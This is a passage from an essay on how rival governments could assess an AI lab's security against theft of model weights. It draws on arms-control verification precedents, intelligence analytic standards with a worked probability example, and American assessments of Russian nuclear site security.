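Another repair is to agree on visible signs. Under SALT II, whether an aircraft counted as a heavy bomber depended on observable differences that showed whether it could do a heavy bomber's job. A lab might similarly agree to keep its weights in a separate building whose only outside connection was very slow. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte would take about three months. That would be a serious obstacle to a thief working over the network, and it would depend on the connection's physical limits rather than the lab's good intentions.

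Satellites cannot see a cable's capacity, so someone would have to inspect it on site. A sign identifying the building would not stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, and it would show every intelligence service which building to target. A lab might accept this if its building were secure enough, but a poorly secured lab would be giving away useful information.

The two governments could instead exchange notices of security incidents. Arms control treaties offer good precedents for sharing information. The ABM Treaty let the two sides disclose information voluntarily through a consultative commission. Scher and colleagues note that under START I, a later treaty on strategic arms, the two sides shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests and any equipment and formatting information needed to read it. This was much simpler than arguing over which encryption mattered.

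An incident notice is harder to trust than missile telemetry. A rival could check telemetry against its own radar, but it has no similar way to check a report of an intrusion into a company's network. A lab can report only the intrusions it has noticed, so the worst-defended lab might send the fewest notices. Its government might also withhold embarrassing notices, or worry that a detailed one would show other attackers what works.

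Still, the assessing state would have some way to test the notices. If its intelligence services were watching a group of hackers, as the Dutch watched Cozy Bear, they would sometimes know about a break-in before any notice arrived. A notice that matched what they had seen would be evidence that the lab detects intruders and that its government reports honestly. A missing notice would suggest that the lab had missed the break-in or that its government had concealed it, but wouldn't show which. This looks like the most useful of the three repairs, mainly because it doesn't require the lab to hide less.

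### What counts as lawful collection

The 1972 promises protected only collection "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Scher and colleagues kept this phrase. It clearly covers satellites, which may pass over any country, and radars, ships and listening stations that stay outside the other state's territory. It excludes a spy plane that enters another country's airspace without permission. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, notes that people generally take "national technical means" to mean satellite observation, not drones or aircraft.

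Hacking is less clear-cut legally. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and some lawyers infer that international law permits it. Governments also disagree about whether hacking violates sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, international law has no specific sovereignty rule against it. France said in 2019 that a state that penetrates French computer systems may violate French sovereignty.

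Even on the British view, a treaty could hardly protect hacking the way past treaties protected satellites. If an intrusion counted as national technical means, a lab that found the intruder and threw him out would be interfering with verification. If the treaty also protected human spies, police who arrested a recruited employee would be interfering too. No government would sign such a treaty, and a lab that complied with it could not be secure.

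Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers human sources separately. It would protect whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, offer them asylum and void any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports. They concede that also paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to defect. A protected whistleblower could be an excellent source on lab security. But confidentiality agreements also help labs keep their secrets, so the treaty would need to specify carefully which disclosures it allowed.

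The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, concluded in 1996, faced a closely related question when they had to decide what evidence a state may use to demand an on-site inspection. The treaty set up a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, open to all members. Some states wanted inspections to depend on that network alone, arguing that countries with better satellites and sensors of their own would use them in a discriminatory way. The United States refused to give way, according to *Article IV*, the American government's analysis of the treaty's verification provisions. Shortly before the June 1996 deadline, the Canadian diplomat moderating the inspection talks complained that many delegations seemed to be "digging deeper trenches", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *CD/PV.738*.

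Under the final text, a state may base its request for an inspection on data from the shared network, on technical information from its own national means, or on both. The sceptics secured an added phrase requiring states to respect each other's sovereignty when they collect such information, though Washington maintained that this added nothing to the existing reference to international law. The treaty also lets a state protect sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing, which makes sense for a military base near a suspicious tremor. A similar rule would do little to protect an AI lab under a treaty about the lab's own security.

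CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists the potential abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which the Chinese delegation held firm late in the talks. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. Washington thought the sovereignty phrase changed nothing, but Beijing had put on record what it would consider unacceptable. The declaration is thirty years old and concerned nuclear tests, but Beijing would probably say much the same about files that a foreign intelligence service obtained from a lab in Hangzhou.

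An AI treaty with similar rules would admit a thermal image of a data centre as grounds for an inspection. It would probably exclude an agent's report or a document copied from a lab's network, which are the kinds of evidence that could show how well the lab protects its weights.

### What reassures also exposes

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have been useful. Inspectors could also have spied. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

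The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this difficulty to explain why arms-control agreements are rare. They consider two states that would both be better off limiting some weapon than racing to build it. Each needs to see enough of the other's activity to catch serious cheating, but whatever a state reveals can also help its rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that no agreement is possible if catching such cheating requires more transparency than the states will tolerate.

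Vaynman describes the trade-off as mild when the secrets an inspector might learn have nothing to do with the agreement, because careful procedures can hide them. It is severe when the fact he needs to check is itself dangerous to reveal, and better procedures can't solve this. Her example is an agreement that requires a state to disclose the locations of its bases, which would also give its enemy a list of targets.

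A lab's security is close to this worst case, since its weak points are exactly what an assessor has to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 kinds of military technology, asking how easily an outsider could distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the technology was used elsewhere. It found that states had reached almost no agreements on technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used, including cyber weapons. A lab's security systems are not weapons, but they have similar features. An outsider can't easily tell good ones from bad ones, and they protect the lab's ordinary business along with its most dangerous models.

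Vaynman argues that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on where the sensor is and whether the other side can understand it. Small, cheap satellites help because they collect more from outside a country without needing its consent. Drones inside a country are more troubling because they can change course, and their owner can't prove what they recorded without revealing how they work. AI analysis has a similar drawback, since a state that hands over harmless-looking data can't be sure what its rival's software will infer from it.

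Daley, who is the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies these arguments to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. He expects the problems to feed on one another:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand stricter verification.
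4. Stricter verification requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original fear worse.

Better AI analysis can speed this up by making even a small amount of data more revealing. To slow it down, Daley proposes a property he calls filterability for monitoring systems. The system would separate the fact that matters for compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

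Lab security poses an additional difficulty. Even a perfect filter that gave the assessing state only a yes or no on whether a lab meets SL3 could reveal sensitive information. A "yes" would be reassuring and reveal little, but a "no" would show a rival government that the lab is worth trying to rob.

### Whether watching from outside avoids the problem

Vaynman argues that agreements based on unilateral monitoring avoid the trade-off altogether. Satellites photograph military bases whether or not there is a treaty, so a state loses nothing further when its rival uses the photographs to check compliance. The argument is persuasive for missile silos, and probably for large data centres.

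The argument is weaker if the treaty also forbids concealment. A state that leaves a site uncovered only because it promised to gives its rival information the rival wouldn't otherwise have had. In effect, it has agreed to a modest form of inspection. In 1972, the exemption for current construction practices limited how much a state had to reveal. A lab that had to expose its access controls or internal traffic would reveal far more.

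If there is no such promise and the rival's service breaks in, the lab's government is exposed without having agreed to it and gets no reassurance about the other side's labs in return. For this kind of evidence, unilateral collection mostly hides the trade-off between exposure and reassurance. Daley similarly notes that the safeguards his proposal puts on agreed monitoring channels can't limit what a national intelligence service infers from its other sources.

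A treaty could most plausibly protect intelligence collection on thieves in third countries, because neither side would have to stop encrypting anything. American and Chinese services could both watch a ransomware gang, or a smaller state's hackers, without looking inside each other's labs. One clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues encourages members, without obliging them, to support each other's national technical means when directed at countries outside the agreement. They had secret AI projects in mind, but governments could extend the idea to the theft of model weights. The cooperation would have limits, because a service that watches a thief succeed also learns how he got in, and might prefer to keep that to itself.

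## Turning the evidence into a graded estimate

A state that can't send inspectors or expect much help from a treaty has to judge a rival lab's security from the evidence its intelligence services collect. That evidence may include the company's published policy, complaints from former employees, some intercepted messages and a satellite photograph of an office building. The minister who reads the assessment will want to know whether the lab can protect its models from theft, and will probably want the answer in a paragraph.

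Intelligence agencies have written rules for turning evidence like this into a written judgment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, sets out its rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress demanded such standards in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. British analysts work to similar rules. China's services have not published theirs, but their reasoning would be the same.

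### A question that could have a wrong answer

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) requires a judgement to be falsifiable and to contain a hypothesis, a word for its probability and a timeframe. "Somebody other than us copied the weights of the lab's unreleased models during 2026" meets this test once the analyst adds a probability, since it is either true or false even if she never finds out which. "The lab's security is poor" is a bad starting point because almost nothing could prove it wrong.

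Judgments about a lab's weaknesses are harder to check. A ransomware gang might be able to rob a lab for years but never try, and nobody would learn whether the analyst was right. She does better to ask about something specific that a thief would need, such as whether one employee acting alone could copy the weights to an outside machine on a given date. Another employee's account or a trial document could show that her answer was wrong.

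Next she lists the explanations that could account for what she has seen. Suppose her service intercepts messages in which a criminal offers to sell the unreleased model of a lab in Hangzhou. (The case is invented.) Each explanation should leave different traces:

| Explanation | What the analyst would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The seller has the weights | He can still run the model after the lab changes its passwords and keys, and he can supply part of a very large file |
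| He has a stolen login | He can answer a buyer's test questions, but loses the model when the lab shuts the account |
| He has an imitation trained on the model's answers | His model does well on ordinary questions and differs on unusual ones |
| He has nothing | He avoids tests, wants payment first, and makes the same offer about other labs |
| The lab or its government has set a trap | The offer is easy to find, and the seller is unusually curious about the buyer |

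The intercepted offer fits all five explanations, so it barely helps her choose between them. A second message, in which the seller complains that his access stopped on Tuesday, would help a great deal. Analysts often keep collecting evidence that fits their favourite explanation without noticing that it fits the others equally well.

She also has to rate her sources. ODNI's list of factors includes a source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that somebody is deceiving the collector. For lab security, it helps to judge separately whether a source is in a position to know and whether he would tell the truth. The criminal knows what he has but has a strong motive to lie about it. A junior engineer who assures a friend that the weights are safe may be honest but not know whether they are. ODNI encourages analysts to add a short statement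 on the sources as a whole, explaining which matter most to the main conclusion.

Finally, she has to separate information from assumption. If her conclusion depends on the lab keeping complete logs, and nobody has told her that it does, she should state this assumption in the estimate and explain how her conclusion would change if it were wrong.

### What silence is worth

Most of the time, the service will have watched for a year without intercepting an offer or seeing any other sign of theft. To decide what to infer from that, the analyst should ask what she would have seen if there had been a theft.

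The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Before looking at this year's evidence, the analyst puts the chance that somebody stole a lab's weights during the year at 30%. If there was a theft, her service would notice it 40% of the time. If there was none, something would still raise a false alarm 5% of the time, perhaps because a criminal was bluffing. Imagine 1,000 labs in this position:

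- Thieves rob 300 of them. The service notices 120 of these thefts and misses 180.
- The other 700 keep their weights. The service raises a false alarm about 35 of these and sees nothing at 665.

The service therefore sees nothing at 845 labs, but thieves have robbed 180 of them, so a year of silence lowers the chance of a theft only from 30% to about 21%. An alarm changes the estimate much more, raising it from 30% to about 77%, because 120 of the service's 155 alarms are real.

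If the service could notice 90% of thefts, it would miss only 30 of the 300. It would then see nothing at 695 labs, and the chance that a theft had occurred at any given one of them would be about 4%. Both services could truthfully report that they had seen no theft. The strength of that report as evidence depends on the chance that the service would have seen a theft, so an estimate that leaves out that chance is close to useless.

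The detection rate also depends on who is stealing. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance of theft by a major state's service and a 10% chance of theft by criminals, and the analyst's service notices a fifth of the state thefts and four-fifths of the criminal ones, which is still 40% of thefts overall. After a year in which it notices none, the chance that criminals have stolen something falls from 10% to about 2%, while the chance that a state has done so falls only from 20% to about 18%. A single figure for theft would hide this difference, which matters a good deal to a government that worries mainly about ransomware gangs.

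Nobody has reliable values for these inputs. A service could count how many of the thefts that later became public it had noticed at the time, but those were probably easier to notice, so the count would overstate how well it detects thefts. The starting figure is also a matter of opinion. An analyst who began at 10% instead of 30% would end at about 47% after the same alarm, so two competent people could disagree about whether a theft was more likely than not. Writing the numbers down at least lets them see where they disagree.

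### Probability and confidence

Analysts usually report such a result in words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, recalled a 1951 paper that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

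Both governments now tie the words to ranges. The British ones come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
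| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British government prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The British and American scales differ slightly, so a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. This could confuse allies who read each other's reports on a lab.

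Each word also covers a wide range of probabilities. In the invented example, the chance of theft was 30% before the silent year and 21% after it, and both are "unlikely" on the American scale. A minister who reads the same word two years running might assume that the service had learned nothing. That would be nearly right if the service notices 40% of thefts, but a service that notices 90% would have moved to "almost no chance" by then.

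Confidence, as distinct from probability, describes how good the grounds for a probability are and how easily new information could change it. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be very sure of that figure. They might also give a football team they had never heard of a 50% chance of beating another unknown team, but revise that figure as soon as they learned that one side's goalkeeper was injured.

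British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An AI lab would usually be complex and changeable, which lowers confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, American agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently, and the directive didn't define them.

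ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers can easily confuse the two. An estimate of the lab in the example might read: "It is unlikely that anyone outside the lab copied its unreleased weights in 2026. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we would probably have missed a theft by a major state." It could then name the evidence that would change the analysts' minds, which the directive also calls for. The estimate's first sentence would be badly misleading on its own. So would the common alternative of writing that a theft "cannot be ruled out", because that is true of nearly every lab in every year.

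### Common errors and how to spot them

**Several reports from one source.** In the invented example, one alarm raised the chance of theft from 30% to 77%. A second, independent alarm would raise it to about 96%, but if the second alarm only repeats the first, the chance should stay at 77%. An analyst in Beijing could easily make this mistake with public reporting on AI labs, for example by counting several articles that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 as separate evidence when they all repeat one Financial Times story. Reports that share phrases or an odd detail, or that add nothing to the earliest report, often have a common source. She should trace each report back to the person with firsthand knowledge.

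**Assuming that the rival works as we do.** Before India's first nuclear test in 1974, American, British and West German analysts assumed that India would not break its agreements with foreign suppliers by using their equipment for explosions. India believed, and had said openly, that a "peaceful" explosion didn't violate the agreements. An American analyst might similarly assume that a Chinese lab with no chief security officer has nobody in charge of security, when somebody with a different title may do the job. A Chinese analyst might assume that Washington guards the networks of its most valuable companies more closely than it does. Analysts making this error tend to write about what any sensible company would do, without evidence of what this company does.

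An accurate account of a lab can be out of date within months, as Anthropic's 2026 overhaul showed. Analysts miss this when they record when a report arrived but not when someone last saw what it describes. If they write both dates beside each claim, they will sometimes find that a conclusion about the present depends on one conversation from two years ago.

**Planted evidence.** In the early 1980s, Argentina was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. According to a former Argentine official, the nuclear attaché at the American embassy asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images. "We misled him and organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged," the official recalled, adding that the attaché later lost his post over it. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which quotes the official, cautions that documents that might show whether the Americans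 were fooled are still classified.

A lab or its government could plant evidence of strong security to discourage thieves, or of weak security to lure them into a trap. The analyst should be suspicious of evidence that answers her question unusually neatly and comes through a channel the rival probably knows about. The best check is evidence from a second channel the rival doesn't control. Planting also makes genuine evidence less informative. If it raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 20%, an alarm would bring the chance of theft to only about 46%.

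Analysts may lean toward the answer that officials want. Officials who want tighter export controls on AI chips may welcome a finding that Chinese labs leak, and officials who want an agreement with Beijing may prefer to hear that the labs are improving. Few analysts would knowingly invent a finding to please them. More often, an analyst accepts welcome evidence quickly and demands more proof of the unwelcome kind, or treats every doubt as favoring the same conclusion. The American government made roughly this mistake about Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s, even though it had excellent instruments. An analyst can check for this bias by asking whether she would accept the same evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion.

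### The dispute over Soviet test yields

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but it was harder to measure its yield precisely enough to tell a legal test of 140 kilotons from an illegal one of 200.

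van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how American analysts did this. They measured the strength of the seismic waves that reached distant stations and worked back to the size of the explosion, or yield, with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They had derived A and B from explosions of known size, mainly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada, and without the correction the formula overestimates its size.

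American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device on an island in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above the 150-kiloton limit. President Carter's administration complained privately to Moscow, which firmly denied any violation. The next year the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, but the smaller correction made a legal test near the limit more likely to look like a violation.

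That risk is easy to underrate because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose yield estimates for tests in Kazakhstan were 3.75 times the true yield, as they had been for Alaska. Making only half of the correction on that scale would still leave the estimates at nearly twice the true yield, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 290.

From 1981 until 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that those who alleged cheating put the largest tests at between 260 and 800 kilotons. Critics also argued, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, that the Soviets had nearly doubled the size of their tests within a year of the Americans' change of method. The same jump would have appeared whether Moscow had noticed the change and exploited it or had simply moved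 its tests up to the legal limit, and an analyst who overestimated every test would have seen violations in both cases.

The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes reworked the measurements by calibrating the Kazakh site with surface waves, which travel along the earth's crust and avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical, at close to 150 kilotons. This suggests that the Soviet Union was testing up to a limit it took seriously. With the best correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than measurement error would produce if every test had been legal.

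#### How officials misused the uncertainty

The US government described its measurements as accurate to within a "factor of two". For a true yield of 150 kilotons, this meant that 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. A defence official told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. It had the same chance of being measured at more than 600, and a government that wanted to cheat could not choose which way the error went.

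In June 1988 William Burns, who directed the American arms control agency, explained to Congress why the administration called Soviet violations likely. The United States couldn't confirm beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying, and "that is why we say that it is likely". Today's American intelligence standard defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, so under it Burns would have been reporting low confidence as a probability. An analyst would make the same mistake by writing that thieves have probably stolen a lab's weights just because nobody can show that they haven't.

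That year the two governments jointly measured one test in each country. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb and timed how fast the blast crushed it. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American test, where CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. Soviet seismologists working from a distance got 140, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test had been legal, and it probably had been, since the excess was within the method's margin of error.

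The Soviet test followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, 1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated the test's yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their margin of error was a factor of 1.62 at the 95% level. Van der Vink and Paine's formula for combining two independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, gives a factor of about 1.6.

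Two measurements that agree on one explosion are modest evidence, and not all the scientists were neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink had directed *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress whose conclusions the administration had attacked. But the administration gave Congress no technical evidence against that study when a committee asked for it, and in February 1990 it stopped describing the violations as likely. Van der Vink and Paine mostly blamed a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether test limits could be verified opposed further limits.

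The geology may be the more useful part of the story for judging AI labs. Applying the Nevada formula to a hundred Soviet tests would have given answers that agreed with each other and were wrong. Agreement between measurements only rules out errors that differ from one measurement to the next, and the faulty correction affected all of them. An American analyst who learned what a badly protected lab looks like from American companies has the same problem when judging a lab in Hangzhou. Frequent security complaints from employees may be a bad sign at a company where people complain freely, but a lack of complaints means little where complaining is dangerous.

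The superpowers could remove the error by exchanging data on tests of known size. The treaty provided for this exchange once it was ratified, so the American failure to ratify helped prolong the uncertainty, and the exchange did not take place until 1988. American analysts have no comparable set of Chinese labs whose true security is known, so they cannot correct their method in the same way.

### How accurate such estimates have been

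Researchers have checked the accuracy of some of the agencies' old judgements, mostly on nuclear weapons programmes. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. The agencies did very badly in the late 1950s and very well in the 1960s, an improvement he attributes to learning from early failures.

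Others are less impressed. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes research by Alexander Montgomery, who saw a decades-old American habit of overestimating nuclear threats. The verdict depends partly on which countries and years a researcher chooses.

Bollfrass compared three countries' agencies. He took American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, and judged each against what historians now know. India tested a device in 1974 and eventually built an arsenal, while Argentina built none and probably never meant to. He counted only full assessments that an agency or government body had written for senior decision-makers, which excluded most day-to-day reporting. He gives no overall percentage, but he tested three ideas:

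- Agencies exaggerate when they think a country has a nuclear rival. This was partly true of India, whose rivals were China and Pakistan, and false of Argentina. Clear overestimates were a minority.
- A country's attitude to treaties and inspections helps analysts. It generally did, and reports from international inspectors were especially useful. The exception was the mistaken trust in India's promises to its suppliers.
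- More information makes estimates more accurate. It did for facilities and equipment, but not reliably for intentions.

The agencies usually described a country's current abilities correctly but did much worse at predicting what it would do. In 1969 the British promised their ministers six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, though they added that India could prepare a mere demonstration in secret. In August 1972 American analysts gave a roughly even chance that India would test within several years. They then paid less attention to the question, and neither government had any warning of India's test in May 1974. An American review later found that analysts had largely ignored the few reports of India's intentions, and that each part of the system had assumed another was responsible for finding hard evidence.

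This record is mildly encouraging for lab security, because the question is mostly what a lab's defences can do now. But the agencies were good at describing reactors and plutonium plants, which outsiders can see and foreign firms had often helped build. West Germany understood other countries' nuclear equipment well, despite having weaker intelligence services than the United States or Britain, because German companies sold it. A lab's access rules are harder to see, more like Argentina's secret enrichment plant, which the British and West German assessments missed. Nobody appears to have checked the accuracy of estimates like the American reports on Russian nuclear sites, which judge how well a foreign site protects what it holds.

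Overconfidence is another reason for caution. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. These were quick survey answers, and professional analysts with time to think may do better. An earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found the analysts too cautious. Nobody can tell whether Chinese officials share the bias. Still, two minutes of training noticeably reduced the survey participants' overconfidence, so training is a quick precaution for anyone about to grade a lab.

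The analysts in Miller's study improved because they eventually learned which countries had built the bomb. Analysts who grade foreign labs will rarely get that kind of answer, because most thefts of weights would stay hidden. A government could partly make up for this by asking a team to grade a domestic lab using only the kinds of evidence it has on a foreign one, and then comparing the grade with what the lab's own security staff know. Washington could do this with a willing American company, and Beijing with a Chinese one. The team would learn how often outside evidence had misled it and how many known incidents it had missed. It would still need to allow for ways a foreign lab might differ from a domestic one, as the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan differed from the one in Nevada.

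## Two cases in which foreign facilities were judged this way

American intelligence agencies have published judgements on how well Russia's nuclear sites and a virus laboratory in Wuhan controlled dangerous material. The Russian case is closer to the problem of AI labs because it was about theft. The Wuhan case was about accidents, but the agencies had much less access there and disagreed publicly about what the evidence meant.

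### Russian nuclear sites

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited about 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in pieces that one or two people could easily have carried away. That was enough for almost 40,000 bombs, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Soviet security had concentrated on keeping outsiders out and watching the staff closely. By the late 1990s the police state was gone and nuclear workers were being paid late, so American officials worried most that an employee might steal material to sell.

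Congress required an annual intelligence report on the safety and security of Russia's nuclear facilities and military forces. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 404i*, requires the report to be unclassified but allows a classified annex. The third report, *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2002), came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. The council issued another edition in December 2004, and ODNI issued later ones under the same title in 2006 and 2011.

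The analysts repeated much of their text from one edition to the next, which makes the changes easy to spot:

| Edition | Security at the sites | Undetected smuggling | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Slowly improving, risks remain | "has occurred" | Extent unknown, concern about the past 10 years |
| 2004 | Slowly improving, risks remain | "has occurred" | Concern about the past 13 years |
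| 2006 | Slowly improving, concern about insiders | "has likely occurred" | Concern about the past 15 years |
| 2011 | Improved, risks remain | "has occurred" | Total since the Soviet collapse unknown |

On ODNI's current probability scale, "likely" would be clearly weaker than a flat "has occurred", which implies near-certainty. But that scale came later, and the analysts never explained why they softened the wording in 2006 or hardened it again by 2011. In the summary of the 2006 edition, ODNI called it "highly unlikely" that the authorities had recovered everything stolen, but in the main text it wrote only "unlikely". A member of Congress could not have told whether these differences in wording reflected new evidence or just editing.

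#### What the seizures supported

The analysts knew of several thefts of weapons-usable uranium. Thieves took 1.5 kilograms from the Luch Production Association in 1992 and about 3 kilograms in Moscow in 1994. In 1999 Bulgaria seized about 4 grams that had probably come from Russia. In every case the National Intelligence Council knew of by 2004, a government had eventually seized the material.

That is less reassuring than it could sound. The council presumably learned of most of these thefts because someone caught the thief, so its list could not show how many thieves had got away.

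The seizures abroad were more worrying than those inside Russia. If uranium from a Russian site turns up in Bulgaria or Georgia, it has already got past the site's guards, its bookkeepers and at least one border. Georgia provided three such cases:

- In 2003 the authorities there arrested an Armenian carrying about 170 grams of highly enriched uranium, which he had allegedly obtained in Russia.
- In 2006 a sting operation caught a Russian trying to sell about 100 grams.
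- In March 2010 the authorities seized another 18 grams, and the case implicated the man arrested in 2003 as the supplier.

ODNI concluded in 2011 that the Georgian cases suggested Russia had been unable to recover all the stolen material. The strongest part of this argument is the link between the 2003 and 2010 cases, which implies that either some of the uranium had stayed hidden for years after the 2003 arrest or the supplier had found more.

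The analysts had to infer that some smuggling went undetected, because seizures can't prove it directly. Several thieves had got a long way before anyone stopped them, so it would have been surprising if the police had stopped every one. The inference is sound, and it explains how the agencies could be nearly sure that undetected smuggling had happened without knowing of any specific case.

#### Why there was no total

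To estimate how much stolen material was still missing, the analysts would have needed to know what share the police had seized. The cases above add up to about 4.8 kilograms, and GAO estimated that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb. If the police had seized half of everything stolen, another 4.8 kilograms would still have been missing. If they had seized a tenth, about 43 kilograms would have been missing, well above GAO's figure. The published reports give no evidence for choosing between these two shares.

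Seizures and reported attempts fell during the 1990s and early 2000s, but this trend was also hard to interpret. The analysts thought security might have improved, smuggling might have declined, or smugglers might have learned to avoid detection. Russia typically didn't publish the results of its investigations, and newspapers often described low-grade uranium as bomb material.

The alternative was to count the remaining material, but a count shows how much is missing only if the original amount is known, and Russia's records were poor. In early 2001 only 20% of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting their inventories to a national database, and the Russian nuclear regulator was still finding anomalies in the accounts in 2003.

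Senator Jay Rockefeller pressed the CIA's director, Porter Goss, on the finding soon after the 2004 edition. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities*, Goss answered that enough material was unaccounted for to build a nuclear weapon, and that he could not assure Americans that none had reached terrorists. A frightened listener might easily have missed that "unaccounted for" doesn't necessarily mean "stolen", since a careless bookkeeper can lose track of uranium that never left the building.

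#### Russia's denials

Russian officials denied that there was a serious problem, but their accounts differed. In October 2002 Yevgeny Adamov, a former atomic energy minister, said of warheads, "Nothing was stolen from us". The next month Yuri Vishnevskiy, head of the nuclear regulator, told reporters about documented cases of nuclear material disappearing, including grams of weapons-grade uranium. The serving minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, acknowledged the losses but claimed that the authorities had recovered everything. In March 2005 he said there had been no thefts of fissile material from Russia's nuclear facilities.

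Something similar happened with warheads. Igor Valynkin, the general in charge of storing them, reported that his forces had twice stopped terrorists from scouting storage sites. In December 2005 he said that nobody had tried to get in. His successor said in 2007 that an investigation had found only mushroom pickers.

The American analysts quoted the denials and mostly believed the admissions. This is usually right, because an official who admits a loss embarrasses his own government and has less reason to make it up. But a regulator who complains of serious flaws is also arguing for a bigger budget and more authority. The analysts were rightly cautious about one of the most alarming reports, a regional security chief's claim to have prevented the theft of 18.5 kilograms of radioactive material in 1998. A ministry official said that "if" thieves had taken that amount, it would have been enough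 for a bomb. The council called the report unconfirmed.

Vishnevskiy's agency was an unusually good source because it inspected the sites and sometimes contradicted the ministers. In 2004 the Russian government merged it into a larger body, and the council worried that the new body might be less strict. A state whose assessments depend on a rival's domestic critics can lose that source through a reorganisation unrelated to intelligence.

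#### What access added

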